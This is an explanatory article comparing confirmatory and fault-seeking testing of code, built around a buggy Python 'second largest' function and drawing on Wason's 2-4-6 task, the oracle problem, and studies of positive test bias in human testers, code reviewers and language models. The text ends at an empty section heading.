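# Confirming a solution or trying to break it: how human and AI reviewers test code and other solutions

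## What separates confirming a solution from trying to break it?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they should have been. Code review means reading a program, or a change to one, and judging whether it is right. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, treats both as testing. "Dynamic" testing runs the software, and "static" testing, which includes reviews, does not. When Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing* first appeared in 1979, a common rule of thumb was that testing took about half the time of a typical programming project and more than half its cost. The introduction to a later edition, published about 33 years later, repeats those figures.

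For most of that period the testers and reviewers were people. Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and code, now do the same jobs. As a tester, a model receives code or a description of it and writes tests for a computer to run. As a reviewer, it receives the code, usually with a description of what the author meant it to do, and returns comments or a verdict. People and models also review mathematical proofs and worked answers in much the same way.

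Any reviewer can check whether the examples supplied with a solution give the promised results, or look for a case that the author never considered. Both are called testing, and both can end in a report that every test passed, but they give very different grounds for believing that the solution is correct.

### A function with a fault

A test consists of an input, a run of the program on that input, and an expected result to compare with the actual one. The best source of the expected result is usually the specification, which states what the program should do. Testers call the source of the expected result the oracle. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. DevelopSense, a website on testing, quotes a 1981 passage in which he allowed oracles to be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the requirements.

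Suppose a specification asks for a function that returns the second largest distinct value in a list of numbers. A programmer writes this, in the language Python:

```
def second_largest(values):
    return sorted(values)[-2]
```

The function sorts the list from smallest to largest and returns the second-to-last item. Its documentation shows a few lists without repeats, such as `[7, 8, 9]`, for which the answer is 8. The function is correct for every list without repeats that has at least two numbers. It fails when the largest value occurs more than once. Sorting turns `[5, 5, 3]` into `[3, 5, 5]`, so the function returns 5, although the second largest distinct value is 3.

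Four checks that a reviewer might make of this function look much alike on the page:

| Check | Where the expected result comes from | Faulty function | Corrected function |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[7, 8, 9]`, expecting 8 | The documentation | Passes | Passes |
| `[5, 5, 3]`, expecting 5 | The function's own output | Passes | Fails |
| `[5, 5, 3]`, expecting 3 | The specification | Fails | Passes |
| What should `[]`, the empty list, return? | Nobody has decided | Stops with an error | Depends on the decision |

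A solution and its description supply a frame of examples, expected results and assumptions, and a reviewer can work entirely within it. A check is confirmatory if its input and expected result both come from the frame, as with `[7, 8, 9]` expecting 8. Such a check is very unlikely to fail. A frame-breaking test takes its input, its expected result or the requirement it checks from outside the frame, though it may still rely on the frame in other ways. "Frame-breaking" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term.

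### Input, expected result, requirement

The two approaches differ most visibly in the choice of input. The test that expects 8 from `[7, 8, 9]` has a good oracle, since anyone who works out the answer from the specification also gets 8. But the test is weak because many wrong functions also return 8 for that list, including ones that return the second smallest value, the median or the mean. The psychologist Peter Wason built a similar trap into a number task in 1960.

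Testers have to choose which inputs to try. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a reference guide to software engineering, defines testing as a check on a finite set of cases selected from a domain that is usually infinite. Myers warns of a natural tendency to select valid and expected inputs and neglect the rest. Even a reviewer who thinks to test repeated values may choose a case that misses the fault. The faulty function correctly returns 3 for `[5, 3, 3]`, because only a repeat of the largest value exposes the fault.

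A reviewer who tests `[5, 5, 3]` and expects 5 has found an input that exposes the bug but recorded the wrong answer as correct. Someone can easily make this mistake by running the function, seeing a 5, finding it plausible because 5 is in the list, and writing it down as the expected result. The first of Myers's testing principles is that the tester should write out the correct output before the run, since otherwise they will take a plausible wrong answer for a right one through "the eye seeing what it wants to see". The software company Evozon, in its account of ISTQB's definition, accepts an existing system, a user manual or a specialist's knowledge as an oracle (the source of expected results), but adds that the oracle "should not be the code".

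Language models make the same mistake. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) studies how faulty code in a prompt affects the tests that models write. One example is `StringUtils.equals`, a method from a widely used Java library that should compare the contents of two pieces of text, even when the program stores them as different types of object. The faulty version used a built-in comparison that returns "false" whenever the types differ, so "abc" stored one way did not equal "abc" stored another way. A model given this code treated the behaviour as intended and wrote a test asserting it. Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the faulty program and fails on the corrected one. The test that expects 5 for `[5, 5, 3]` is misguided. If it expected 3 instead, it would be fault-revealing, because it would fail on the faulty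 program and pass on the corrected one.

The function stops with an error on an empty list because there is no second-to-last item. The specification doesn't cover what should happen when there is no second largest value, so it is unclear whether this error is a fault. The same gap applies to `[5, 5]`, for which the function returns 5. Running the code more often won't settle either case, so somebody has to ask the people who wanted the function what it should do.

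ISTQB distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs in the setting where they work. A function can pass the first and fail the second. For example, the numbers might be contest scores, and the caller might want the score of whoever took second place. If two contestants tied at 5, the right answer may well be 5, and the word "distinct" in the specification would be the mistake. The programmer who wrote the code is the reviewer least likely to notice. Myers points out that a programmer who has misunderstood the requirements will probably carry the misunderstanding into the tests as well. The tests then agree with the code, and every test passes.

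The difference between a wrong result and an unsettled requirement also decides what counts as a counterexample. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, set the matter out formally. A claim has conditions *H* and a proposition *P*, and it holds if every input *x* that meets the conditions also makes the proposition true:

*H*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*)

A counterexample is an input *x*\* for which *H*(*x*\*) is true and *P*(*x*\*) is false. For programs, *H*(*x*) means that *x* meets the problem statement's format and limits, and *P*(*x*) means that the program solves the problem for *x*. To check a proposed counterexample, Sinha and colleagues use a script to confirm that the input is permitted, then run the suspect program and a known correct one on it. The counterexample is valid if the outputs differ. `[5, 5, 3]` meets this standard because the outputs are 5 and 3.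 The empty list does not meet it yet, because nobody has specified whether the function must accept empty lists or what it should return for one.

### The oracle problem

Sinha and colleagues could rely on a correct program because they took their problems from programming contests, whose organisers publish solutions. Most testers don't have one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the resulting difficulty of finding an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program behaves correctly on a given input. It notes that researchers had made many advances in nearly four decades of work on generating test inputs automatically, but had paid much less attention to automating oracles. A computer can produce a million lists of numbers in seconds, but without an automated oracle, a person has to work out the right answer for each.

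Barr and colleagues report that specifications, when they exist at all, quickly fall out of date, and that ordinary documentation is often partial and ambiguous, so testers can't always rely on either for the correct answer. Some programs are written because nobody knows the answer. The oracle for those may have to be a second program, written independently, whose agreement with the first counts as evidence that the answer is right.

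Barr and colleagues also describe how an oracle can be wrong. They treat an oracle *D* as a function that accepts or rejects a record of a test, *a* (its input and output), and compare it with an imaginary oracle *G* that is always right. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct (*D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*)), and complete if it accepts everything correct (*G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*)). An oracle that treats the faulty function's own output as the correct answer is neither sound nor complete, because for `[5, 5, 3]` it accepts 5, which is wrong, and would reject 3, which is right.

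Cem Kaner, who taught software testing for many years, describes two corresponding errors in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. A miss occurs when the tester believes that a program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm occurs when the tester believes that it failed although it behaved properly. When the verdict concerns a whole solution, these errors are a false acceptance and a false rejection, respectively. Kaner holds that no oracle rules out both, because no one can list everything about a system that a test ought to examine. For example, a program that adds 2 and 2 and gets 4 has matched its expected output, but something is clearly wrong with it if it took ten hours.

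Testers therefore use partial oracles, which are checks that can detect some wrong results without the right one for comparison. The simplest is to see whether the code crashes. This catches the failure on the empty list but misses the one on `[5, 5, 3]`, where the function returns a wrong answer without crashing. A better check for this function is that the second largest distinct value must be smaller than the largest. A result of 5 from `[5, 5, 3]` breaks that rule, so the reviewer can tell it is wrong without working out that the answer should be 3.

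This helps explain why reviewers are drawn to confirming a solution. Documentation examples already include the expected results, and reviewers can get an answer for any other input by running the program. Working out the expected result independently takes thought, and sometimes a conversation with whoever wrote the requirement.

### Testing in order to find errors

Myers thought the trouble began earlier, with what programmers believed testing was for. Myers's section on the psychology of testing lists some common definitions of testing: demonstrating that errors are absent, showing that a program performs its functions correctly, or establishing confidence in it. Myers calls these "upside-down" and instead defines testing as "the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors". The tester should assume that the program contains errors, a safe assumption for almost any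 program, and try to find as many as possible.

Myers argues from psychology that people pursue the goals they set themselves, so a tester who wants to show that a program works will tend to choose data on which it does. His definition also reverses the usual idea of success, since a successful test is one that makes the program fail. By that standard, the input `[5, 5, 3]` with expected output 3 is a successful test, and `[7, 8, 9]` with expected output 8 is not.

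Taken literally, that is too strict. Old Dominion University's *Testing*, a set of course notes, calls it "a bit silly" to withhold the word "successful" when large numbers of tests have run without a failure. ISTQB's list of typical test objectives includes both "causing failures and finding defects" and building confidence in the quality of the product. O'Reilly's *Software Testing Foundations* connects the two by saying that confidence rises when a thorough test finds few failures or none. The thoroughness of the test matters a great deal. If the second-largest function passed on twenty more lists of distinct numbers, that would add almost nothing to the case for its correctness. Passes on lists with a repeated maximum, with negative numbers and with only two items would be much stronger evidence, because a faulty function could well have failed on them.

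Confirmatory checks are still useful for showing that a later change has left existing behaviour alone, which testers call regression testing. Suppose a colleague rewrites the second-largest function to go through the list once instead of sorting it, to make it faster. Running `[7, 8, 9]` again and getting 8 is now informative, because the rewrite could easily have broken that case. Barr and colleagues observe that regression testing implicitly assumes the previous version can serve as the oracle for existing behaviour. That assumption is reasonable when the change is only meant to improve speed. But a pass means only that the behaviour is the same as before, so if the old version was wrong, the new one is wrong in the same way.

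A test that records `[5, 5, 3]` giving 5 shows how this can go wrong. It accurately records what the function currently does, and it might usefully warn a colleague that a rewrite has changed something other code depends on. But if someone reads it as a statement of what the function should do, repairing the function will look like a mistake because the test will then fail. A test that expects 3 exposes the fault, shows when the repair has worked, and then stays in the test suite as a regression test. Its input and expected answer become part of the frame that the next reviewer receives.

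## When can a confirming test never reveal the error?

The second-largest function will pass every test that uses a list without repeats, because the fault only shows when the largest value occurs more than once. A well-known psychology experiment has the same structure. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it.

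### The 2-4-6 task

The students wrote down sets of three numbers and their reason for choosing each set, and after each one Wason told them whether it fitted the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they continued until they found the rule, gave up or ran past 45 minutes. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

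Most students first thought of a narrower rule. The most common wrong rule they announced was that the numbers went up by two each time. A student with that idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. Every set that goes up by twos also fits the actual rule, which is only that the numbers go up, so the student could keep trying such sets forever and always hear "yes".

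Only six of Wason's 29 students announced the right rule on their first try. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the students eventually found the rule. It also reports the same habit of testing to confirm in eleven language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

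Wason used the students' written reasons to classify each set of numbers they tried as compatible if it fitted those reasons or incompatible if it broke them. The ratio of incompatible to compatible sets averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. Fifteen of the 22 tried no incompatible sets before announcing a rule. The six successful students also tested more sets before announcing a rule, an average of 8 compared with 3.68 for the other 22.

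Six people are too few to give a reliable ratio, but later studies have also found low success rates. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) puts the rate at about 20% on the first attempt across several studies. In its own untrained control group of 60, about 37% found the rule within three attempts.

Hearing "no" more often would not necessarily have helped the students, because a "no" can be consistent with a wrong idea. If a student who believes the rule is "increasing by two" tries 6, 4, 2 and hears "no", that is what the idea predicted. A "yes" to a set that the idea excludes, such as 2, 4, 7, would refute it. Wason points out that students didn't need a better theory to find such a set. They could take numbers that had already fitted, change them to break the rule they had in mind, and see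 whether the new numbers still fitted the actual rule.

### Testing where the answer should be yes

Wason's results became a standard illustration of "confirmation bias", the tendency to look for evidence that one is right. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argues instead that people follow a positive test strategy, which means they examine cases where their hypothesis predicts a "yes". People can do this without wanting to be proved right, and the test may well return a "no", which would refute the hypothesis.

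Whether that can happen depends on how two sets overlap. Let *H* be the cases that the hypothesis covers and *T* the cases that really have the property in question. A positive test picks a case from *H*, and it refutes the hypothesis if the case turns out not to be in *T*. A negative test picks a case from outside *H*, and it refutes the hypothesis if the case turns out to be in *T* after all. The chances of a refutation are therefore:

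Positive test: *P*(not *T* | *H*)

Negative test: *P*(*T* | not *H*)

The vertical bar means "given", so the first expression is the share of the cases in *H* that lie outside *T*. For someone who believes that the rule is "increasing by two", Klayman and Ha's analysis works out as follows:

| True rule | How the sets relate | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | *H* lies inside *T* | Never refute | Can refute: 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" |
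| Three even numbers | *H* and *T* overlap | Can refute: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | Can refute: 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers | *T* lies inside *H* | Can refute: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | Never refute |
| Increasing by two | *H* and *T* are the same | Never refute | Never refute |

Wason deliberately chose a task that fits the top row. When *H* lies inside *T*, no case in *H* is outside *T*, so *P*(not *T* | *H*) is zero and positive tests can't reveal the error. In the third row, a student who took the usual advice too literally and tried only numbers that did *not* go up in twos would go badly wrong. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation". One is testing cases that the hypothesis says will lack the property, and the other is testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Both lead to the same tests in Wason's task, but they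 often lead to different tests in other tasks.

People rarely know which row they are in, so Klayman and Ha ask which kind of test is more likely to reveal an error. They conclude that it is often the positive test, because the things people form hypotheses about tend to be rare. Suppose that a program checks 100 payments for fraud, and the hypothesis is that the payments it flags are the fraudulent ones. It flags ten, and ten are fraudulent, but only five of the flagged payments are among them. Checking a flagged payment (a positive test) reveals an error in 5 cases out of 10 (50%), while checking an unflagged one (a negative test) reveals an error in 5 cases out of 90 (about 5.6%). Both groups contain five mistakes, but the unflagged group is nine times as large. More generally, if *H* and *T* each make up a share *p* of all cases and don't coincide, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times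 as likely as a negative test to refute the hypothesis. That makes it nine times as likely when *p* is 10%, and equally likely when *p* is 50%.

The argument only works if the hypothesis is about the right size. Even Wason's rule is rare enough, because, as Klayman and Ha note, it covers only about a sixth of all triples if the numbers come from a large range. But "increasing by two" covers a tiny part of that sixth. Positive tests also find only one kind of mistake. Someone who checks every flagged payment will find all five false alarms and none of the five frauds the program missed. Which mistake matters more depends on the job. In Klayman and Ha's examples, an employer may worry most about hiring someone incompetent, whereas a doctor screening for a serious infectious disease should worry about the patients who tested negative.

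### How many tests are enough?

A reviewer's hypothesis about a program is usually that it gives the right answer for every permitted input. *H* is then all permitted inputs, and *T* is those that the program handles correctly. If the program has a fault, *T* lies inside *H*, as in the third row of the table, and only a positive test can reveal it. Calling the second-largest function on `[5, 5, 3]` and expecting 3 is a positive test, because a reviewer who believes the function is correct predicts that the test will pass. Telling reviewers to avoid positive tests would therefore be bad advice. They miss faults because they draw inputs from only part of *H*. If that part is the lists without repeats, it lies inside *T*, and none of their positive tests can reveal the fault, as happened with Wason's students.

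Let *q* be the share of the inputs a reviewer draws from that would expose the fault. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q*, the chance that a single test reveals the fault, is 1%, then the probability that 300 tests all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding it. If *q* is zero, no number of tests will find the fault.

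The value of *q* depends on the choice of inputs as much as on the fault. Here is the same faulty function with lists of three whole numbers drawn at random from different sets:

| Lists to draw from | Share that exposes the fault (*q*) | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Any three numbers from 0 to 9 | 13.5% | 21 |
| Any three numbers from 0 to 999,999 | About 0.00015% | About 2 million |
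| Three different numbers | 0 | No number is enough |
| Lists whose largest number occurs exactly twice | 100% | 1 |

The first figure comes from counting the 1,000 possible lists of three digits, 135 of which have a largest digit that occurs exactly twice. (Ten more have three equal digits, but the specification doesn't settle the right answer for those.) Widening the range to a million numbers makes the test far worse, even though it looks more thorough, because random numbers from such a wide range hardly ever tie. In the last row, a reviewer who wonders about ties needs only one test.

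The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but tests written by hand seldom are. Twenty variations on one example may reveal little more than one test would. The formula also assumes that the reviewer will recognise a wrong answer. If the reviewer copies the expected result from the function's output, even `[5, 5, 3]` won't expose the error, and *q* is effectively zero for every set in the table.

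The examples that come with a solution can make *q* zero for two reasons. First, the programmer has probably run them already and fixed the code or the example if one failed, so a reviewer who reruns them is mostly repeating checks that the program has passed. Second, a programmer who never thought of ties will write neither code to handle them nor an example that contains one. Examples can still reveal an error if the documentation is out of date or if nobody has ever run them.

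Making up new inputs that resemble the examples may not help either. Branchini and colleagues explain that 2, 4, 6 leads people to rules that are too specific, because they notice the even spacing and overlook that the numbers go up. Similarly, a reviewer who starts from `[7, 8, 9]` might try larger numbers, negative numbers and a different order without noticing that every list so far has had three different numbers. The reviewer can use the method that was open to Wason's students, which is to change a passing list so that it breaks the pattern. Given `[7, 9, 9]`, for example, the function returns 9 when the answer should be 7.

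The same arithmetic shows how much evidence a run of passes provides. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, explains that an observation is weak evidence about a hypothesis unless it is much more or less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A correct function passes *n* valid tests with probability 1, and a faulty one passes them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. After 300 passes with *q* at 1%, the results are about 20 times as likely from a correct function as from a faulty one. A reviewer who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be about 95% sure that this fault is absent. With *q* at zero, both functions pass every test, so the reviewer should still be at 50% for this fault, though the tests may have ruled out others.

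### Choosing, interpreting and defending

Nickerson uses "confirmation bias" to mean seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes, usually without the person realising it. The term therefore covers several habits, and a reviewer can have one without the others.

Wason's task mainly concerns how people choose evidence, which for a reviewer means choosing inputs. According to Nickerson, people choose one-sidedly even when they have no stake in the answer, so a reviewer who didn't write the code can still choose one-sided inputs. Judging somebody else's idea may still help. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) found that undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to think them up.

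Once a test has run, the tester still has to interpret the result. In one experiment that Nickerson describes, two groups watched the same video of a child taking an academic test. Those who believed that the child came from a well-off background rated her performance above her grade level, and those who believed the opposite rated it below. Similarly, a tester who believes the code is correct may see it return 5 for `[5, 5, 3]` and find that reasonable.

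People may also defend a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. Nickerson recounts a study in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received scores unrelated to their answers. Even after the researchers told them that the scores were arbitrary, those who had received good scores rated their own ability higher than those with bad scores did. Some of Wason's students did something similar. After Wason rejected one student's rule, the student announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, then that the gaps between the numbers were equal, then that one adds the same number each time. These are nearly the same rule in different words. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people explain a spell's failure by saying that it was pronounced wrongly. A programmer who responds to a failing test by saying that nobody would ever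 enter a tie may be doing the same thing, or may be right about the requirements.

It is uncertain how closely these habits go together. In *On a generality of confirmation bias*, Teovanović and Berthet gave 200 people nine tasks that measured bias in searching for evidence, weighing it and remembering it. The bias was strongest in the search, although they note that the tasks were originally designed to measure that. People's scores on the different tasks correlated only modestly, at 0.22 on average, and the paper concluded that the three biases are relatively independent. *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle, 2024) put more weight on what the measures share, and found a common factor across the different kinds of task "at least to some extent". Neither result would justify inferring that a reviewer who chooses tests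 narrowly will also misread a failure or refuse to accept one. The studies also measured memory rather than the defence of a belief, so they don't show whether refusing to accept a failure goes with the other habits.

A test suite shows which inputs somebody tried, and from that one can often work out whether the tests could have exposed a particular fault. It doesn't show why the tester chose those inputs. According to Nickerson, Norman Wetherick raised this objection to Wason's experiment in 1962. A student who tries 3, 5, 7 may be hoping to confirm "increasing by two" or trying to rule out "ascending even numbers". Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, in which some people evidently understood how to refute an idea and many did not. Wason's students had written down their reasons, which testers seldom do. If a suite includes no ties, the reviewer may have wanted the function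 to pass, not thought of ties, or had little time.

The expected results give limited evidence of how someone interpreted the task. A test that expects 5 from `[5, 5, 3]` shows that a wrong answer got through, but not whether somebody judged it to be right or a tool copied it from the output. To see whether anyone defended a belief, one would have to look at the review comments or the history of changes. If a test expected 3 and failed, and somebody then changed the 3 to a 5, the change is worth asking about, though the customer may have wanted ties to count.

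## Do human testers and code reviewers look for failures?

Wason designed his puzzle to catch people who tried only examples that fit their own idea. Software testers work on more ordinary problems, usually with a written specification and some training, so they might do better. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*. People with varying expertise did functional testing, which means running a program to check whether it does what its specification describes. They tended to test only the functions that the specification described. For a form specified to accept ages from 18 to 65, for example, such a tester will enter 30 but may never try 17, a letter or a blank.

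In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) examined how testing was affected by the tester's expertise, the completeness of the specification and the presence of errors in the program. Testers favoured positive tests in every condition. Expertise and a more complete specification each reduced this preference somewhat, but errors in the program, surprisingly, sometimes increased it. In a second study, testers talked aloud while testing, and their remarks suggested that they got their ideas for tests from the specification.

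The best-known figure comes from *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005), a review first published in 1993. It reports that for every test that challenged the program, testers ran about four designed to show that it worked (positive tests). Skilled computer scientists who had no specification made one up and still ran mostly positive tests.

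### What counts as a positive test

The four-to-one ratio is less damning than it sounds because it depends on how the researchers sorted the tests. In the 1994 experiments, positive tests used valid inputs, which the program is supposed to handle, and negative tests used invalid ones. By that standard, the input `[5, 5, 3]` with an expected output of 3 is again a positive test, although it exposes the fault.

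*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) classifies tests differently from earlier research. It calls tests "consistent" if they are consistent with the specification and "inconsistent" if they go beyond it, without necessarily contradicting it. In the first experiment of the series, a test was consistent if it checked anything stated in the specification, including how the program should treat bad input. For example, if the specification says that a phone-number field doesn't accept letters, typing letters into it is a consistent test. If the specification says only that the field accepts digits, checking whether it also accepts a plus sign is an inconsistent test.

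The two methods can give different answers for the same test, and neither picks out the test that matters most for the second-largest function:

| Test | Sorted by whether the input is valid | Sorted by whether the specification covers it | Exposes the fault with ties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[7, 8, 9]`, expecting 8 | Positive | Positive | No |
| `[5, 5, 3]`, expecting 3 | Positive | Positive | Yes |
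| `[7, "x", 9]`, when the specification says to reject text | Negative | Positive | No |
| `[7, "x", 9]`, when the specification doesn't mention text | Negative | Negative | No |

A tester could therefore find every fault while writing four positive tests for each negative one, or write only negative tests and miss the fault with ties. The ratio also doesn't measure how many tests were confirmatory in the narrower sense, where both the input and the expected result come from the supplied examples. A test can be both frame-breaking and positive by either method, as `[5, 5, 3]` is if the documentation has no example with a tie.

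In *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark found that negative tests, which check something the requirements don't specify, produced more failures per test than positive ones. In 2011 they asked 14 master's students to write a program that scores a game of bowling, and to test it as much as they thought sufficient. All the programs had the same interface, so the researchers could run every student's tests on everybody else's program. The students' 146 positive tests produced 226 failures across the programs, or about 1.5 per test, and their 71 negative tests produced 348, or about 4.9 per test.

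These are counts of failures, and one fault may cause several failures. A program that mishandles the last frame of the game could fail a dozen tests. Some failures of negative tests may not have revealed a fault at all. For example, the requirements might not mention a roll that knocks down eleven pins, when there are only ten. One student's program might stop with an error, and another's might ignore the roll. If each student wrote a test that expected their own program's behaviour, each test would fail on the other's program, although nobody had decided which behaviour was right.

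Čaušević, Shukla and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, made a similar comparison with volunteers from Infosys, an Indian software company. Only 29% of their tests were negative, but these revealed 71% of the defects found. On average, a negative test revealed about six times as many defects as a positive one. The difference was statistically significant, which the student experiment was too small to establish. This result is good evidence that these programmers would have found more defects if they had replaced some of their positive tests with negative ones. It doesn't show what share of the defects they missed, because the 71% is a share of only the defects that the tests found. To measure what was missed, researchers need to know what faults the code contains, usually because they planted them.

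### Reasoning puzzles and defective files

In *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias* (2010), Gul Calikli and Ayse Bener tested people directly instead of examining the tests they wrote. They gave Wason's 2-4-6 task to 36 employees of a large European telecommunications company and 28 graduate students of computer engineering. All 64 also took a written test based on another of Wason's puzzles. In that puzzle, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, K, 3 and 7. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the other side. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. No letter behind the 3 could break it, but people who want to verify the rule tend to choose that card.

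Calikli and Bener then looked at ten releases from 2009 of the company's customer-service software. They identified 124 groups of developers who had worked on the same files, averaged each group's puzzle results, and compared the averages with the share of the group's files that had defects. The puzzle results accounted for about 42% of the variation in that share.

This is weaker evidence of a link between confirmation bias and bad code than it looks, because the 124 groups were different combinations of the same few developers (the paper gives the number as 12 in one place and 17 in another). One person who wrote many defective files could affect the figures for dozens of groups. The puzzle results also included general scores and the time people took to finish, so some of the 42% may reflect reasoning ability or speed rather than a preference for confirming evidence.

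The figures for individual developers are much less consistent. Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010), in *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, could match only five of the company's developers to files they had created. One of the five gave up on the 2-4-6 task, and 86% of that developer's files had defects, compared with between 0% and 38% for the other four. But among those four, the developers who did better on Wason's own measure, the ratio of triples tried that broke their idea to triples that fitted it, had more defective files. The two with the highest ratios had defects in 38% and 20% of their files, while the two with the lowest had defects in 11% and none. Calikli and colleagues acknowledge that they need more data, and five developers are too few to settle the matter.

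Another odd result was that all the company's testers who were classed as "falsifiers" (people who try to disprove rules) from their card puzzle answers had reported fewer bugs than average. Testers who reported more bugs also let more defects through to customers, with a correlation of 0.82. Calikli and Bener suggest that these testers may have been given worse code. If so, a high bug count partly measures how many bugs there were to find. The researchers also point out that the counts treat trivial and serious bugs alike.

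Calikli and colleagues tested 88 people from four companies and a university. They found no significant correlation between years of experience and how well people tested their ideas on the 2-4-6 task, either for the 27 with testing experience or for the 50 with development experience. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefit of expertise in the 1994 experiments. A tester may learn over the years that programs often fail on blank fields without getting any better at number puzzles. The graduate students did better than the employees on the abstract card questions and even on those with a software theme. Calikli and colleagues attributed this to courses in theoretical computer science, but the students, who had chosen to take a further degree, may have been better at such questions before they started.

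### Testing against the clock

Time pressure is easier to study than experience because researchers can control how much time each person gets. In the first of the time-pressure experiments, at the University of Oulu in Finland, first-year master's students designed tests from a specification. People in a trial run had needed about 45 minutes. One group got 30 minutes, with a reminder of the time left after 15 minutes and every five minutes after that, while the other got an hour and no reminders. Students designed far more consistent tests than inconsistent ones, and time pressure didn't make the imbalance worse.

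The answer changed after three replications, when Salman and colleagues analysed all four experiments together and found that time pressure significantly increased the preference for consistent tests. The results differed between sites, and the researchers couldn't identify any feature of the sites that explained why. So the effect probably exists, but a manager can't assume it will be the same size, or even noticeable, in a particular team.

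It is also unclear how time pressure affects a tester's thinking. Someone who works through the specification before looking for gaps will have less time for the gaps if the session is cut in half, so the mix of tests would change even if the tester were just as keen to find failures. The Oulu students designed tests but didn't run them, so their results can't show how many more faults they would have missed with less time. Salman and colleagues recommend using automated tests for the behaviour that the specification describes, so that people can spend their limited time on what it leaves out.

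### What code reviewers notice

Experiments on code review can measure missed faults more directly, because the researchers plant the faults themselves. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review one of two small changes to a Java program. Almost three-quarters had at least three years of professional experience. Each change came with its own tests and contained three planted faults, two of one type and one of another. Half of the developers saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two matching faults, and the researchers recorded whether they found the remaining two.

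In the first change, the comment was about a "null" value, which in Java marks something as missing. The program would crash if other code passed it a null. Reviewers seldom check for this because they expect whoever calls the code to supply a proper value. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the program returned a wrong result.

| Fault still to be found | Found by those who saw a comment | Found by those who saw none |
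|---|---|---|
| First change: null input, same type as the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: corner case, same type as the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: null value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Reviewers who had seen the comment about a null were about five times as likely to find the other null. (Their odds of finding it were 12 times as high, but with so few people the true figure could be from about 2 to 68.) The comment about a corner case made no clear difference, perhaps because reviewers already look for corner cases.

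Spadini and colleagues expected a comment to distract reviewers from other types of fault, but found no significant evidence that it did. The groups were small, though, so the drop from 82% to 67% in the second row could reflect a moderate effect that the experiment couldn't detect. These developers probably weren't immune to suggestion, because in a separate task about 70% of them overestimated how common the letter T is in English words after seeing a series of words that all contained it.

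The right-hand column also gives a rough idea of how much people miss without a hint. In total, those reviewers missed 44 of 84 chances to find a fault, or 52%. The share could be quite different in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the faults and the reviewers didn't know the code. But the reviewers were mostly experienced and had been told to find as many defects as possible, yet fewer than one in eight noticed the null input in the first change.

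Afterwards, Spadini and colleagues showed the developers the faults they had missed and asked why. Some said they had concentrated on the program's logic and ignored nulls. Others said they had assumed the tests covered all the corner cases, or that the tests made them forget the one that mattered. People aren't always right about why they missed something, especially once they have seen the answer. Still, these explanations suggest that a reviewer who sees passing tests can come to believe somebody has already considered the unusual inputs, even when nobody has.

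If tests can mislead a reviewer in this way, reading them first might matter. Spadini and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which some developers read the changed tests before the changed program. These developers found as many defects in the program as other reviewers did, and more in the tests, but they noticed fewer problems that would make the program hard to maintain. Reading the tests first therefore seems to have shifted the reviewers' attention towards the tests without helping them find more defects in the program.

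### Why people stay close to the specification

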